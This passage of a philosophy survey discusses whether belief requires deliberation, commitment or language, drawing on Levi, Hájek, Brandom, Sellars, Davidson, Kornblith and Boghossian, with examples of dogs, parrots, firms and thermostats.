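The example shows only that an account of moving pens does not entail that anyone has an obligation. A contract may still consist only of people, paper, courts and customs, all of which may be entirely physical. If one signature is binding and another is not, something else must differ too. Perhaps one of the signatories was an actor on a stage. Levi can fairly say that "belief" is not a concept of physics, but it does not follow that some physical systems lack beliefs. To show that, he would also have to say which systems can take on commitments.

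### Betting on one's own choice

Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" stands for two claims. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* gives the example of a diner who is deciding between red and white wine. Levi's weak thesis is that while she is deciding, she must regard both choices as serious possibilities, so she cannot be certain which she will make. His strong thesis is that she should not assign any probability to either choice, such as a 70 per cent probability to ordering red. Her friends may still assign probabilities to her choice, and she may assign them to a choice she expects to make next week.

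His argument for the strong thesis uses a bet. Suppose red wine is worth 10 units of satisfaction to her and white is worth 6. Someone offers her a bet that pays 5 units if she orders red and nothing if she orders white. She now has four options whose values depend on the price of the bet.

| Option | Value if the bet costs 4 | Value if the bet costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, with the bet | 11 | 10 |
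| Red, without the bet | 10 | 10 |
| White, with the bet | 2 | 1 |
| White, without the bet | 6 | 6 |

If the bet costs 4, she should take it and order red. Even if it costs 5, she breaks even on the bet if she orders red. So she should be willing to pay up to 5 units for a bet that pays 5.

Decision theorists often measure how probable a person thinks something is by dividing the highest price she would pay for a bet on it by the prize. Someone who would pay at most 45 pence for a bet that pays a pound if it rains gives rain a probability of 0.45. By this measure, the diner's probability of ordering red is 5 divided by 5, or 1, which Levi interprets as complete certainty. But if she is certain to order red, the weak thesis implies that white was not really an option for her. By the same reasoning, whenever one option is better than another, the worse one is not really an option, so the principles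 of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi thinks these principles must sometimes rule options out, so he rejects the assumption that the diner has probabilities for her options.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that paying 5 units for a prize of 5 makes sense only if the diner is sure that she will order red. If she thinks she might change her mind when the waiter arrives, she risks losing 5 units with no chance of a gain. She may be willing to take the bet and order red as a package without being willing to take the bet on its own. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he is unsure whether he will change lanes.

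Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that there is no room for such doubts. If ordering red with the bet is one of her options, she controls the whole package and will get it if she chooses it. One can consider the bet on its own only if the choice of wine is not up to her. In that case she may assign that choice any probability she likes, but she is not deliberating about it. Levi also corrects a common reading of his view, on which it is incoherent to have probabilities for one's own options. He claims only that they are useless in deliberation, because one cannot use them to work out what the options are worth.

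Rabinowicz had already conceded that a person has no ordinary betting rate for a choice she is making, because the offer of a bet can give her a new reason to choose one way or the other. He concludes that betting rates do not always measure probabilities. Hájek gives the example of being highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably still be awake at five in the morning, but it would be silly to infer that, without the bet, he has no view about whether he will sleep. This is a serious problem for Levi, who acknowledges that his argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates.

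This leaves the charge, also made by Wolfgang Spohn, that such probabilities are useless. Suppose the diner judged on Monday, from long experience, that there was a 90 per cent chance she would order red on Friday. When she opens the wine list on Friday, she has learned nothing that casts doubt on her estimate, so she seems to have no reason to give it up. Rabinowicz thinks that keeping it does no harm and may even save her time, since she need not think hard about an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to choose.

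Some choices are also hard to understand without such estimates. In one puzzle, a man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in the city where he predicted the man would go. Death's predictions are very reliable, so the more the man leans towards Aleppo, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better Damascus looks. But as the man starts to lean towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better. The natural explanation of his wavering is that he keeps revising his estimate of what he will do.

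Hájek also questions other parts of the argument. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she were, she might not yet know which choice was rational, and she deliberates to find out. An ideal reasoner who saw the answer at once would not need to deliberate. The diner can also be certain that she will order red and still be able to order white. And while she is making up her mind, she can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to drink a shot of petrol.

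The strong thesis fails, but a forecast still cannot take the place of a decision. A doctor cannot replace her decision about what to prescribe with a forecast based on her past habits. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends a similar position. It rejects a blanket ban on using self-predictions in deliberation, but holds that what a person would do if she were fully rational and strong-willed matters even when she is neither. A doctor who knows that she tends to give in to patients who demand antibiotics may sensibly ask a colleague to see them, but her prediction that she would give in does not make giving in right. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, also thinks that Hájek has refuted some bad arguments without addressing the most plausible version of the thesis.

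The strong thesis would have given Levi a sharp boundary between deliberating agents and mechanisms that merely follow laws. Without it, a system could accurately estimate what it will choose next and still be deliberating. Levi already allows observers to predict what a deliberating person will do, so being predictable to others doesn't rule out deliberation.

### What a firm can do that a thermostat cannot

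Levi's view implies that a thermostat has no commitments. But he counts institutions among the agents that fall short of rationality, so governments and firms must have commitments. A firm has no brain of its own, which raises the question of what it has that a thermostat lacks.

Levi's description of human beings, as Hinzen reports it, suggests that a system has commitments only if it sets itself a standard and judges its own actions by it. Levi says that this is how we try to be rational, though we are not rational beings. Being evaluated by other people is not enough. An engineer can judge a thermostat against its specification and say that it should have switched the heating on by now, and if that were enough, the thermostat would have commitments.

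Suppose a car manufacturer accepts its engineers' finding that one of its models has faulty brakes. Its sales records show that it sold 2,000 of these cars in Norway, but no employee has put the two facts together. The firm is still committed to the conclusion that some cars in Norway have faulty brakes, just as Jones was committed to the conclusion about Sue's father-in-law. When a regulator points this out, the firm can recall the cars and change how its departments share information, which Levi would call therapy, or it can reopen the question of whether the brakes are faulty, which he would call inquiry.

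A thermostat with a stuck sensor can do neither. One built to compare two sensors and recalibrate itself could correct some of its own failures, but it could not reconsider whether 19 degrees was a sensible temperature or use its readings to draw conclusions about anything else. The dog under the oak is harder to classify. It is flexible, but it shows little sign of regarding a fruitless dig as a failure to meet a commitment it had taken on.

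A plausible test is whether a system can take a position with implications beyond the case at hand, recognise when its conduct does not fit that position, and revise either the position or the conduct. Robert Brandom also understands belief in terms of commitment, but he focuses on the exchange of reasons between speakers.

The firm is an imperfect example because it does these things through employees who deliberate. It shows that a commitment need not belong to any one person, but not that commitments could exist without people who deliberate. The test also creates a problem for Levi because it describes what a system can do, and an engineer might one day build a machine that passes it. If passing were enough for having beliefs, we could infer the machine's attitudes from a description of how it worked after all. Levi could reply that passing only makes a system eligible to take on commitments,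 as being an adult of sound mind makes someone eligible to sign contracts. We would still need a normative principle to determine what the system had committed itself to. This reply preserves the gap between facts and obligations, but it gives no reason to rule out machines in advance.

### Is there any science of the mind left?

Hinzen objects that Levi leaves very little for a science of the mind to study. If we can identify attitudes only when we evaluate people by a standard of rationality, researchers can measure how far people fall short of that standard and look for remedies. But they cannot discover how a rational mind works, because on this view no such mind exists in nature.

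Hinzen's alternative comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics, which distinguishes a speaker's competence, her knowledge of the grammar of her language, from her performance, what she actually says and understands. The rules of grammar allow sentences of any length, but people make mistakes and lose track of very long sentences because their memory is limited. Linguists still treat grammar as a real system in the mind that helps to explain speech through its interaction with memory and other systems, rather than as only an ideal to which speakers aspire. Hinzen sees no reason to treat reasoning differently. On this view, when rational principles fail to predict behaviour, this shows only that other systems interfere.

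He also cites a study by Valerie Kuhlmeier, Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn, who found that five-month-old infants do not readily apply to people the physical principles they apply to inanimate objects. Hinzen concludes that we see intentions around us because of the kind of mind we have, not because we have adopted certain values. The study counts against the idea that people first perceive a purely physical world and then add minds to it by evaluating it. But evidence about how infants perceive people does not settle what makes it true that a person has a belief, since infants might also perceive intentions where there are none.

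Hinzen suspects that the ban on self-prediction protects the theory of rationality from refutation. When a theory makes false predictions about people, we usually conclude that it is false of them. Levi concludes instead that people must not assume they will choose rationally, an assumption he calls smug. Hinzen is also unconvinced by Levi's refusal to treat the norms that guide deliberating agents as blueprints for automata. Hinzen says that deliberation is a process one can describe functionally, and that how people and robots differ in this respect, if they do, is an empirical matter.

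In reply to the main complaint, Levi can say that how well people fulfil their commitments is an empirical question, as Hinzen acknowledges, and that psychologists remain free to study the dispositions by which people do so. He objects only that models built from beliefs and desires do not predict behaviour very well. He could add that competence is no substitute for commitment. Suppose psychologists found that the human faculty of reasoning, even without fatigue or poor memory, leads people to expect tails after a run of heads. This tendency would be part of human competence and would explain a good deal of gambling. It would still be a mistake, and a gambler who learned about it ought to correct for it, although a description of her competence would not imply that she should.

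This shows that a science of the mind cannot replace norms of reasoning, but it does not establish step 5, the claim that beliefs and desires are by nature open to normative evaluation. Hinzen can agree that the gambler reasons badly and still regard her expectation as a natural state that she would be in even if no standard applied to it. He accepts that rational beliefs belong in scientific explanations of some behaviour, alongside less rational mechanisms such as sour grapes, in which people stop wanting something because they believe they can't have it. Levi allows that "Jones believes" can refer to Jones's dispositions, though he counts them as belief because they fulfil a commitment. A naturalist would count them as belief because of how they help produce Jones's behaviour, and could count whatever makes the dog dig under the oak as belief for the same reason.

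## Belief as a move in the exchange of reasons

Levi ties belief to commitment but leaves it unclear what a system must be like to take on a commitment. Robert Brandom, building on the work of Wilfrid Sellars, answers that the system must take part in a practice in which speakers make claims and ask one another for reasons. If he is right, step 5 of the argument is true, because a belief is by nature something that one can ask its holder to justify.

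Donald Davidson also concludes that only creatures with language have beliefs, but he starts from the possibility of being mistaken. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he allows that attitudes can be beliefs and desires however confused and unjustified they are. If his argument works, it therefore shows, without relying on any claim about justification, that dogs have no beliefs.

### What a thermometer lacks

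In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars thinks that knowing by looking that something is green takes more than reliably saying "This is green" when one sees green things in normal light. If a man called Jones did this reliably, other people could infer from his words that something green was in front of him, much as they infer the temperature from a thermometer. Sellars uses the philosopher H. H. Price's label, the "thermometer view", for the idea that such reliability is enough for knowledge.

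Jones's reliability gives his reports authority, since other people can depend on them. But Sellars holds that Jones must recognise this authority himself. He must know that his saying "This is green" is a good sign of something green, and in what conditions. A thermometer may be as reliable as Jones, but it lacks this knowledge.

This seems to lead to a regress. Jones presumably knows that he is reliable because he has called many things green and they were green. If he had to know at the time that they were green, he would already have needed to know that he was reliable, and so on back to infancy. Sellars replies that Jones only has to know now that those things were green. As a child he said "green" out of trained habit, without knowing that the things were green, and as an adult he can cite those occasions as evidence. The reply stops the regress, but it requires Jones to remember more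 than people normally can, since they normally remember only what they were aware of at the time.

Sellars concludes that when we call someone's state knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", not describing it empirically. He describes this space as one "of justifying and being able to justify what one says". McDowell explains in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* that when we say Jones knows something, we are still claiming that a fact obtains, but it is what Sellars elsewhere calls an epistemic fact.

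This sounds much like Leite's claim that being justified is being able to justify. But Sellars's remark is about knowledge, and a creature might have beliefs without knowing anything. A conclusion about belief requires his more radical thesis that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts depends on language. On his view, a baby can have sensations of red, but it cannot notice that something is red until it has acquired the concept by learning to use a word.

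### A parrot that says "That's red"

In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" in exactly the circumstances in which a person would report something red. The parrot and the person are equally good at telling red things from others. Brandom calls what they share a reliable differential responsive disposition, and he thinks it is necessary for knowledge of the world but nowhere near sufficient. Iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others, has such a disposition too, and so do thermostats and land mines.

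The person, unlike the parrot, understands what she is saying. Brandom explains this understanding as a practical ability to tell what follows from a claim, what would be evidence for it and what it rules out. Someone who reports that a ball is red will treat it as coloured, accept that it is red if she learns that it is scarlet, and not hand it over when asked for a green one. The parrot does none of this, though a listener may draw conclusions from its squawk, as she might from the needle on a gauge.

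The person sees that the ball is red and says so, without inferring it. But her words count as a report only because they can serve as a premise or a conclusion in reasoning, so no language could consist entirely of such reports. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, from his Dewey lectures, Brandom (2018) draws a similar distinction between concepts that only label things and concepts that describe them.

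A trainer might teach the parrot to say "coloured" after "red" and to shriek when anyone calls a red ball green. Brandom would presumably say that the parrot still lacked the concept and had only acquired more dispositions, because he thinks a claim also involves endorsement. A person who says that the ball is red vouches for that claim. She allows others to rely on it in their reasoning, and she accepts that they may ask what entitles her to say it. Levi's commitments bind a person to the consequences of her beliefs, and Brandom's also make her responsible to other speakers.

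### Keeping score in a tie shop

Brandom compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score on one another. Simonelli (2020) sets out the rules in *The Normative/Agentive Correspondence*. A speaker who is committed to a claim is obliged to make it if suitably prompted, and to respond to appropriate challenges. A speaker who is entitled to a claim is, roughly, permitted to make it. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other.

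In a story by Sellars, John works in a tie shop and is good at telling colours apart. The shop installs electric lights, which make some blue ties look green. Suppose every tie in the shop is a single colour, and a customer who knows about the lights asks John about one of the blue ties that look green. The table shows the score the customer keeps on John.

| What happens | What John is committed to | What John is entitled to |
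|---|---|---|
| John says that the tie is green. | It is green, coloured and not blue. | It is green, coloured and not blue. |
| The customer remembers the lights and points out that they make blue ties look green. | It is green, coloured and not blue. | It is coloured. |
| John looks at the tie in the doorway and says that it is blue, but does not take back his first claim. | It is green, it is blue, and it is coloured. | It is coloured. |
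| John says that the tie only looked green. | It is blue, coloured and not green. | It is blue, coloured and not green. |

John is committed from the start to the claim that the tie is coloured, though he never says so and may not have thought it. The customer's objection removes his entitlement to "green" but not his commitment to it, so he must now give her a reason or retract the claim. At that point he could still regain the entitlement by checking the tie in daylight and finding it green. Once he has also said that it is blue, he cannot be entitled to either claim until he withdraws one of them, even though he has just seen the tie in excellent light.

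John's last remark illustrates Sellars's account of how things look. When he says that the tie looked green, he reveals the same disposition that first made him call it green, but this time he does not endorse the claim. The remark is useful only to someone who already knows how to endorse claims about colour and can therefore withhold endorsement.

There is no official score, and a second customer who knew nothing about the lights would think that John was entitled to his first claim all along. John can also be entitled to a claim that he can't defend himself. Sellars thinks John must know that he is a reliable judge of colour, but Brandom thinks it is enough for the customer to know it, so he rejects step 2 of the argument. But Brandom does require John to be the kind of creature from whom one can sensibly demand a reason.

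Simonelli thinks this account is incomplete because it describes a thinker only as others see him, an objection he traces to John McDowell, Sebastian Rödl and others. Suppose the parrot is behind a curtain and a customer takes it for an assistant. She will assign it commitments, and for a while the score will look much like John's. But her scorekeeping does not give the parrot beliefs, so something about the parrot itself has to matter. Simonelli suggests that the obligations a scorekeeper assigns should correspond to what the thinker finds he can and cannot judge. For example, the customer thinks John must accept that the tie is coloured if it is blue, and John cannot help judging it to be coloured once he sees that it is blue.

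Simonelli intends this to supplement Brandom's theory. But it also makes language seem less essential, because a creature that had never spoken to anyone might still find that one judgement compelled another.

### Can an animal make inferences without words?

The dog that stops digging under the oak when it smells the bone by the fence behaves as if the bone could not be in both places. This is a practical grasp of incompatibility, at least for bones. Brandom could say that the smell merely caused the dog to dig somewhere else. But his account of understanding appeals to practical abilities, so he needs to explain why this one does not count.

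Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, accepts most of Brandom's framework and argues that some animals satisfy it. Part of his evidence is that crows and Amazon parrots can do relational matching tasks. In such a task, an animal might see a card with two identical shapes and then have to choose between a card with two other identical shapes and a card with two different ones. None of the shapes on the first card appears on the others, so the animal has to match the relation between the shapes rather than the shapes themselves. Nelson concludes that these birds have the concepts of same and different.

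The result is awkward for Sellars, who thought that awareness of resemblances requires language. It is less awkward for Brandom, who can grant that the birds respond to an abstract relation and still ask whether they vouch for anything when they pick a card.

Nelson also argues that if learning a concept required language, nobody could ever learn one. His target is philosophers who hold both that grasping one concept requires grasping many others and that grasping any concept requires taking part in a practice with norms. A child with no concepts would then seem unable to acquire a first one. Sellars's answer to the regress about Jones suggests how the child could start, by acquiring habits of speech that only later amount to making claims. But if trained habits can gradually turn into concepts, it is hard to see why they must be habits of speech.

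### Which tree does the dog have in mind?

Davidson discusses a story by Norman Malcolm in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, but the dog does not see this and barks up the oak. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson raises two difficulties. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, and her words can show which of these she believes. It is hard to know what would show this in the dog's case.

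Davidson also thinks that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs, for instance that trees grow, need water and burn. There is no fixed list of required beliefs, but someone who believed none of these things would not have a belief about trees. If we try to attribute a belief about a tree to a dog, he says, we soon find other beliefs that the dog would need to have but that we have no idea how to test for.

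These are good reasons to doubt that the sentence "The cat went up the oak tree" captures exactly what the dog thinks, but weaker reasons to doubt that it thinks anything. The dog may pick out the tree by its position and smell, and think of it as something climbable rather than as a living thing that needs water. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* defends a similar view, that animals have simple thoughts, and accepts that the difficulties Davidson raises show how far thought does depend on language. Davidson himself admits that they suggest only that there probably can't be much thought without language.

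Davidson also concedes that we have no practical alternative to explaining and predicting what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. But he imagines someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and supposes that one wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may be justified in supposing this, but Davidson knows it is false because he knows that people with that desire designed the missile. The comparison shows that a useful attribution can be false. It gives weaker support to the claim that attributions to dogs are false, because nobody with the desires we attribute to dogs designed them. Davidson also acknowledges that animals behave far more like us than missiles do.

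### The missing coin

His main argument is meant to fill this gap. Davidson (1975) had already linked thought to the interpretation of other people's speech in "Thought and Talk", and "Rational Animals" sets out the argument in two steps: a creature must have the concept of belief to have a belief, and it must have a language to have that concept.

Davidson supports the first step with an example in which he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He is surprised, and he thinks surprise involves more than a change of mind. He has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, and so form a belief about a belief, namely that his earlier one was false. A creature that could not be surprised in this way might be startled, but Davidson thinks it would have no beliefs.

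Davidson's argument is weakest in the step from changing one's mind to being surprised. Anyone who believes there is a coin in his pocket could plausibly find out something that changed his mind, but it doesn't follow that he must be able to think about the belief he has given up. When the dog digs under the oak and finds nothing, it may stop, sniff the hole and try somewhere else. We might explain this by saying that it expected a bone and has registered that there isn't one. Both states are about the ground, not the dog's own mind. Davidson can refuse to call this surprise, but he would then need to explain why a believer must be capable of anything more.

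He offers one when he says that a belief can be true or false, so grasping the concept of belief means grasping the idea of a world independent of what one thinks. But the fact that beliefs can be false does not imply that everyone who has a belief understands that it might be false, any more than the fact that bones can break implies that everyone with bones has the concept of a fracture.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that Davidson uses "the concept of belief" in different senses at different points. In a demanding sense, taken from developmental psychology, a child has the concept if she understands that other people can have false beliefs. Researchers usually test this by asking the child where someone will look for a toy that was moved while that person was away. Most three-year-olds get this wrong, although they can talk and obviously have beliefs, so in this sense the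 first step, that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, is false. In a less demanding sense, a creature has the concept if it has some grasp of an objective reality. This makes the first step more plausible, but Roskies thinks that evidence from animals and infants counts against the second step, that having the concept requires language, because creatures without language seem to have such a grasp. The argument looks sound only if the meaning of "the concept of belief" changes between the steps, which makes it invalid. Roskies notes that the psychologist Susan Carey, in work unpublished at the time, questioned how researchers had interpreted some of this evidence.

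Davidson's second step requires that only language could give someone the idea of an objective world. He has good grounds for saying that language is enough, because two people who talk to each other must be able to think about the same objects and disagree about them. But he also needs to show that nothing else could be enough, and he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

He gives an analogy instead of an argument. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell an object's direction but not its distance. Moving would give him a second line of sight, and the point where the two lines cross would fix the distance. He suggests that two creatures who respond to the same object, and to each other, similarly fix the object as something independent of them both, with language as the baseline between them. Even if the analogy is apt, it may not prove what he wants. Montminy points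 out in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that it would show at most that a thinker must be capable of this kind of interaction, not that she must ever have engaged in it.

A story by Donald Weiss, which Davidson retells, poses a stronger challenge to the second step. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without a language, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. He has learned to soften metal in a fire and hammer it into shape. One day he finds a new metal that stays hard when he heats it. He tries again more carefully, fails, paces, and then sits motionless for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again and succeeds.

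Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and thoughts about his beliefs. Since Arthur has no language, Davidson must either deny that he is surprised or give up the second step. He complains that Weiss's vocabulary begs the question, but he does not offer a better description of those fifteen minutes. *Animal Minds* (1998) uses another case to argue that a creature without language could reveal beliefs about beliefs through its behaviour. Although these cases are imaginary, they can test whether the concept of thought requires language. If we can make sense of Arthur, it does not, whatever is true of actual dogs.

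### Denial or doubt?

Couto (2022) reads Davidson more cautiously, as meaning only that nobody could ever confirm that animals think, not that they do not think. She points to a passage in "Thought and Talk" where he calls what he has outlined a proposal that we need not accept.

Her discussion of vervet monkeys illustrates the doubt. Young vervets often give the wrong alarm call, and on one interpretation the adults correct them. Davidson would not take this as proof that the monkeys understand that a call can be wrong. He says elsewhere that toilet training a dog is like fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. The dog then behaves as we want, but it has not learned that its earlier behaviour was incorrect. He is right that training alone does not teach anyone what a mistake is. But adults also train children, and at some point the children do learn this, so the comparison cannot show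 that the monkeys never do.

"Rational Animals" is hard to reconcile with Couto's reading. In it, Davidson says that we can keep explaining animals' behaviour by their attitudes while recognising that they have none, and he concludes that only communicators are rational. Even if Couto's reading is right, it does not support step 6, which is a denial rather than a doubt.

### Chimpanzees that grunt to their superiors

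Nelson's boldest proposal is that some animals make commitments to one another. Chimpanzees give pant grunts, calls that signal submission, to chimpanzees of higher rank. On Nelson's view, a chimpanzee that pant-grunts commits itself to a place in the hierarchy, and one that pointedly withholds the call commits itself to a different place. Others can infer from this how it will behave, and can hold it responsible if it behaves otherwise.

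This comes closer to Brandom's model than the parrot does, because the call matters to the chimpanzee that makes it as well as to those that hear it. But entitlement seems to be missing. Suppose a young male stops grunting to an older one, who attacks him. The attack punishes the young male, but it is not obviously a demand for a reason. If he fights back and wins, he has not produced evidence that he already outranked the older male. He may instead have gained the higher rank by winning. Rank is unusual because a chimpanzee can acquire it by successfully behaving as if it already had it, whereas John cannot make a blue tie green by insisting that it is.

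Pant grunts also concern little except rank. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley argues that an animal can have reasons despite this kind of limitation. She distinguishes the idea that a reason makes an action appropriate from the agent's own perspective and the idea that a reason is something the agent can use in general inferences. The dog may have a reason to dig where it smells a bone even if it can do nothing else with the thought that smells are evidence. Brandom treats the two ideas as inseparable. If Hurley is right, the dog could have reasons of its own in a few areas of life and be moved by mere causes in the rest.

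### Beliefs that make sense of behaviour

Brandom also concedes something to the dog's owner. He says that we can sometimes make sense of the behaviour of creatures capable of thought, in his sense, by crediting them with inferences about how to get what they want. We do the same with Malcolm's dog. It wants the cat and takes the cat to be in the oak, so it paws at the oak.

Brandom can reply that we do all the inferring in the dog's case. We know what follows from the cat's being in the oak, and we attribute this knowledge to the dog to make sense of what it does. On this view the dog, like the missile, has beliefs only in a derivative sense. But the missile's beliefs really belong to its designers, whereas the dog's could belong only to the dog or to the people watching it, and the dog would go on chasing cats even if nobody were watching.

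We also attribute beliefs to people because they make sense of behaviour, sometimes contrary to what those people say. When Diane scratched the executive's car, an observer might well have said that part of her still believed he was to blame, whatever she sincerely said about responsibility. If so, even someone who can talk can have a belief without claiming it and being ready to defend it. Brandom could point out that Diane, unlike the dog, can be confronted with what she did and asked to defend the belief or drop it. But this difference concerns what we can demand of her once she has the belief, and it does not show that the dog has none.

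The parrot example cannot settle the matter either, because the parrot neither answers for what it says nor uses the information that something is red. The dog uses the information that the cat is in the oak in many ways, although it will never answer for it.

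## Justification without reflection

A dog that cannot give reasons for its beliefs may still be justified in holding them. According to reliabilism, a theory that Alvin Goldman made prominent in the 1970s, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Eyesight in good light and memory for places are such processes, in dogs as well as people, but wishful thinking is not. A dog that watched someone bury a bone under an oak is therefore justified in believing the bone is there, even if somebody has since moved it. A doctor is likewise justified in believing a laboratory report that is wrong because two samples were swapped, provided that such reports are usually right.

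If reliabilism is true, step 2 of the argument is false, because a belief can be justified by coming from a reliable process even if the believer can give no reason to trust that process. But reliabilism does not refute step 6, the conclusion that non-deliberating systems have no beliefs. A thermometer is reliable, but that does not show that it has beliefs, since reliabilism is only a theory of when beliefs are justified. Davidson could be a reliabilist about people and still deny that the dog believes anything.

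### A clairvoyant with no evidence

In *Reflection On*, Smithies discusses BonJour's counterexample to simple reliabilism. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his power causes him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that this belief is justified. BonJour calls it irrational and irresponsible, because believers have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and Norman would have dropped this one if he had done so.

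Many people agree that Norman is unjustified, but BonJour's explanation is that only reflection can make a belief justified. People never reflect on most of what they learn from perception, memory and other people, so his explanation implies that hardly any of these beliefs are justified.

Ernest Sosa tries to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge requires only a true belief that comes from a reliable faculty, while reflective knowledge also requires the believer to appreciate that the belief has such a source. Hilary Kornblith, a leading critic of philosophers' emphasis on reflection, thinks this distinction is no more worth drawing than one between knowledge acquired on weekdays and knowledge acquired at weekends. Smithies objects instead that Sosa gives Norman's hunch the same status as a child's belief about what she sees.

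### Two regresses

Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that nobody could satisfy BonJour's requirement. He describes a driver, Ben, who plans to turn left on Main Street, sees construction blocking the route and changes his mind about how to get home. Kornblith's regress applies to Ben as follows.

1. Suppose that a belief is justified only if its holder has reflected on it and justifiably concluded that he holds it for good reasons.
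2. Then Ben is justified in believing that Main Street is blocked only if he also justifiably believes that he has good reasons for thinking so.
3. That belief about his reasons is itself a belief, so it is justified only if he has reflected on it too and justifiably concluded that he holds it for good reasons.
4. The same applies to this new conclusion, and to every later one.
5. Ben cannot complete an infinite series of reflections.
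6. So if the supposition is true, neither Ben nor anyone else is justified in believing anything.

BonJour cannot stop the series by allowing Ben's belief about his reasons to be unjustified. As Chudnoff (2015) points out in *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith*, such an unjustified belief could not help justify the belief about the road.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder published a similar argument in 2012 about acting and thinking for reasons. It begins with the fact that deliberating is itself something people do. The doctor's prescription can illustrate the argument.

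1. Deliberating is a voluntary activity. When the doctor considers an antibiotic, for example, she thinks about allergies before she thinks about the dose.
2. People do voluntary things for reasons. The doctor starts with allergies because an allergy would rule the drug out.
3. Suppose that people do something for a reason only if they have first deliberated about whether to do it.
4. Then the doctor must already have deliberated about whether to start with allergies.
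5. That earlier deliberation was voluntary too, so she must have deliberated about how to conduct it, and so on without end.
6. Since she could never have begun, people must be able to do some things for reasons without deliberating about them first.

Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary. They say that once we see that such processes must exist, we can recognise them everywhere. Deliberation is valuable in difficult situations, but it relies on the same capacities that it enhances. McAninch (2015) notes that critics, including Arpaly, Schroeder and Peter Railton, have raised this kind of regress against Korsgaard's requirement that people be moved by recognising their reasons as reasons.

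### What an ability to reflect would add

The two regresses refute any view that requires a person to actually reflect each time, but Leite requires only that the walker in the snowy meadow be able to cite the footprints.

An ability to reflect does not obviously lead to a regress, just as someone who can add one to any number need not have counted to infinity. There would be a regress if being justified meant being able to complete every further round of reflection, because, as Smithies observes, even the most reflective people can manage only so much length and complexity. But Leite asks for reasons for the belief itself, not for a justified belief about one's own justification, and he requires people to be able to answer certain objections, not an endless series of them. Kornblith's regress therefore does not apply to Leite's account.

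Arpaly and Schroeder think their argument also works against appeals to merely possible deliberation. Suppose the doctor starts with allergies for a reason only because she would have decided to do so if she had deliberated. She would also have to do this imagined deliberation for reasons, which would require another imagined deliberation. Nobody has to carry out these deliberations, but the explanation never ends.

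This is a good objection to the claim that possible deliberation is what connects a person to her reasons. It has less force against the claim that only creatures with a general ability to deliberate can have reasons of their own. Similarly, only someone who knows the rules of chess can resign a game, but we can explain what makes her act a resignation without imagining her playing another game. Defenders of the deliberation requirement can therefore keep it as a claim about abilities. But if processes without deliberation can connect the doctor to her reasons, these defenders need to explain why similar processes could not do the same for a dog.

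Another requirement that survives is that a belief have what Chudnoff calls reflective standing. A person's belief has this standing if she has good reason to think she holds it for good reasons, whether or not she has ever thought so. Someone who believes there is a hand in front of her because she sees one may have such a reason simply because of how she came to believe it. The requirement avoids the regress because she need not form any belief about her belief. But it is so weak that it may not exclude the dog, unless having a reason to think something requires being able to think it.

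### The bird with the broken wing

In *Reasoning and Reflection*, Boghossian (2016) defends a larger role for reflection by asking what distinguishes reasoning from one thought merely causing another. A habitually depressed man thinks, "I am having so much fun", and this makes him think, "But there is so much suffering in the world." The content of the first thought explains why the second occurs to him, but he has not inferred anything. Boghossian thinks the man would have made an inference only if he had taken the first thought to support the second and drawn his conclusion because of that. Even then, he could have reasoned badly, since people can be wrong about what supports a conclusion.

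Kornblith applies a version of his regress argument to this view. If taking one thing to support another means having a belief about support, that belief must play a part in the reasoning, and the thinker then seems to need a further belief about the part it plays. Boghossian replies that the regress follows only if the belief about support is an extra premise. This belief could instead be a background condition that enables the thinker to move from premise to conclusion, and it could also be tacit. People who have learned to operate a lift soon press the right buttons while thinking about something else, but the rules still guide them. Boghossian suggests that the rules of language and reasoning may have guided people tacitly from the start.

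Kornblith's favourite example of reasoning without reflection is the piping plover, a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. If somebody walks the same path every day without disturbing the nest, the plover stops performing for that person, but it performs again when a stranger takes the path. A frog, by contrast, will swallow one lead pellet after another as if they were flies. Kornblith infers that the plover combines what it sees with what it remembers, and he counts this as reasoning. Boghossian thinks the plover is only following a more complicated built-in rule than the frog's. He argues that an alarm system and the part of the brain that controls breathing also pass from one informational state to another because of their content, without reasoning. He even doubts that the plover has beliefs.

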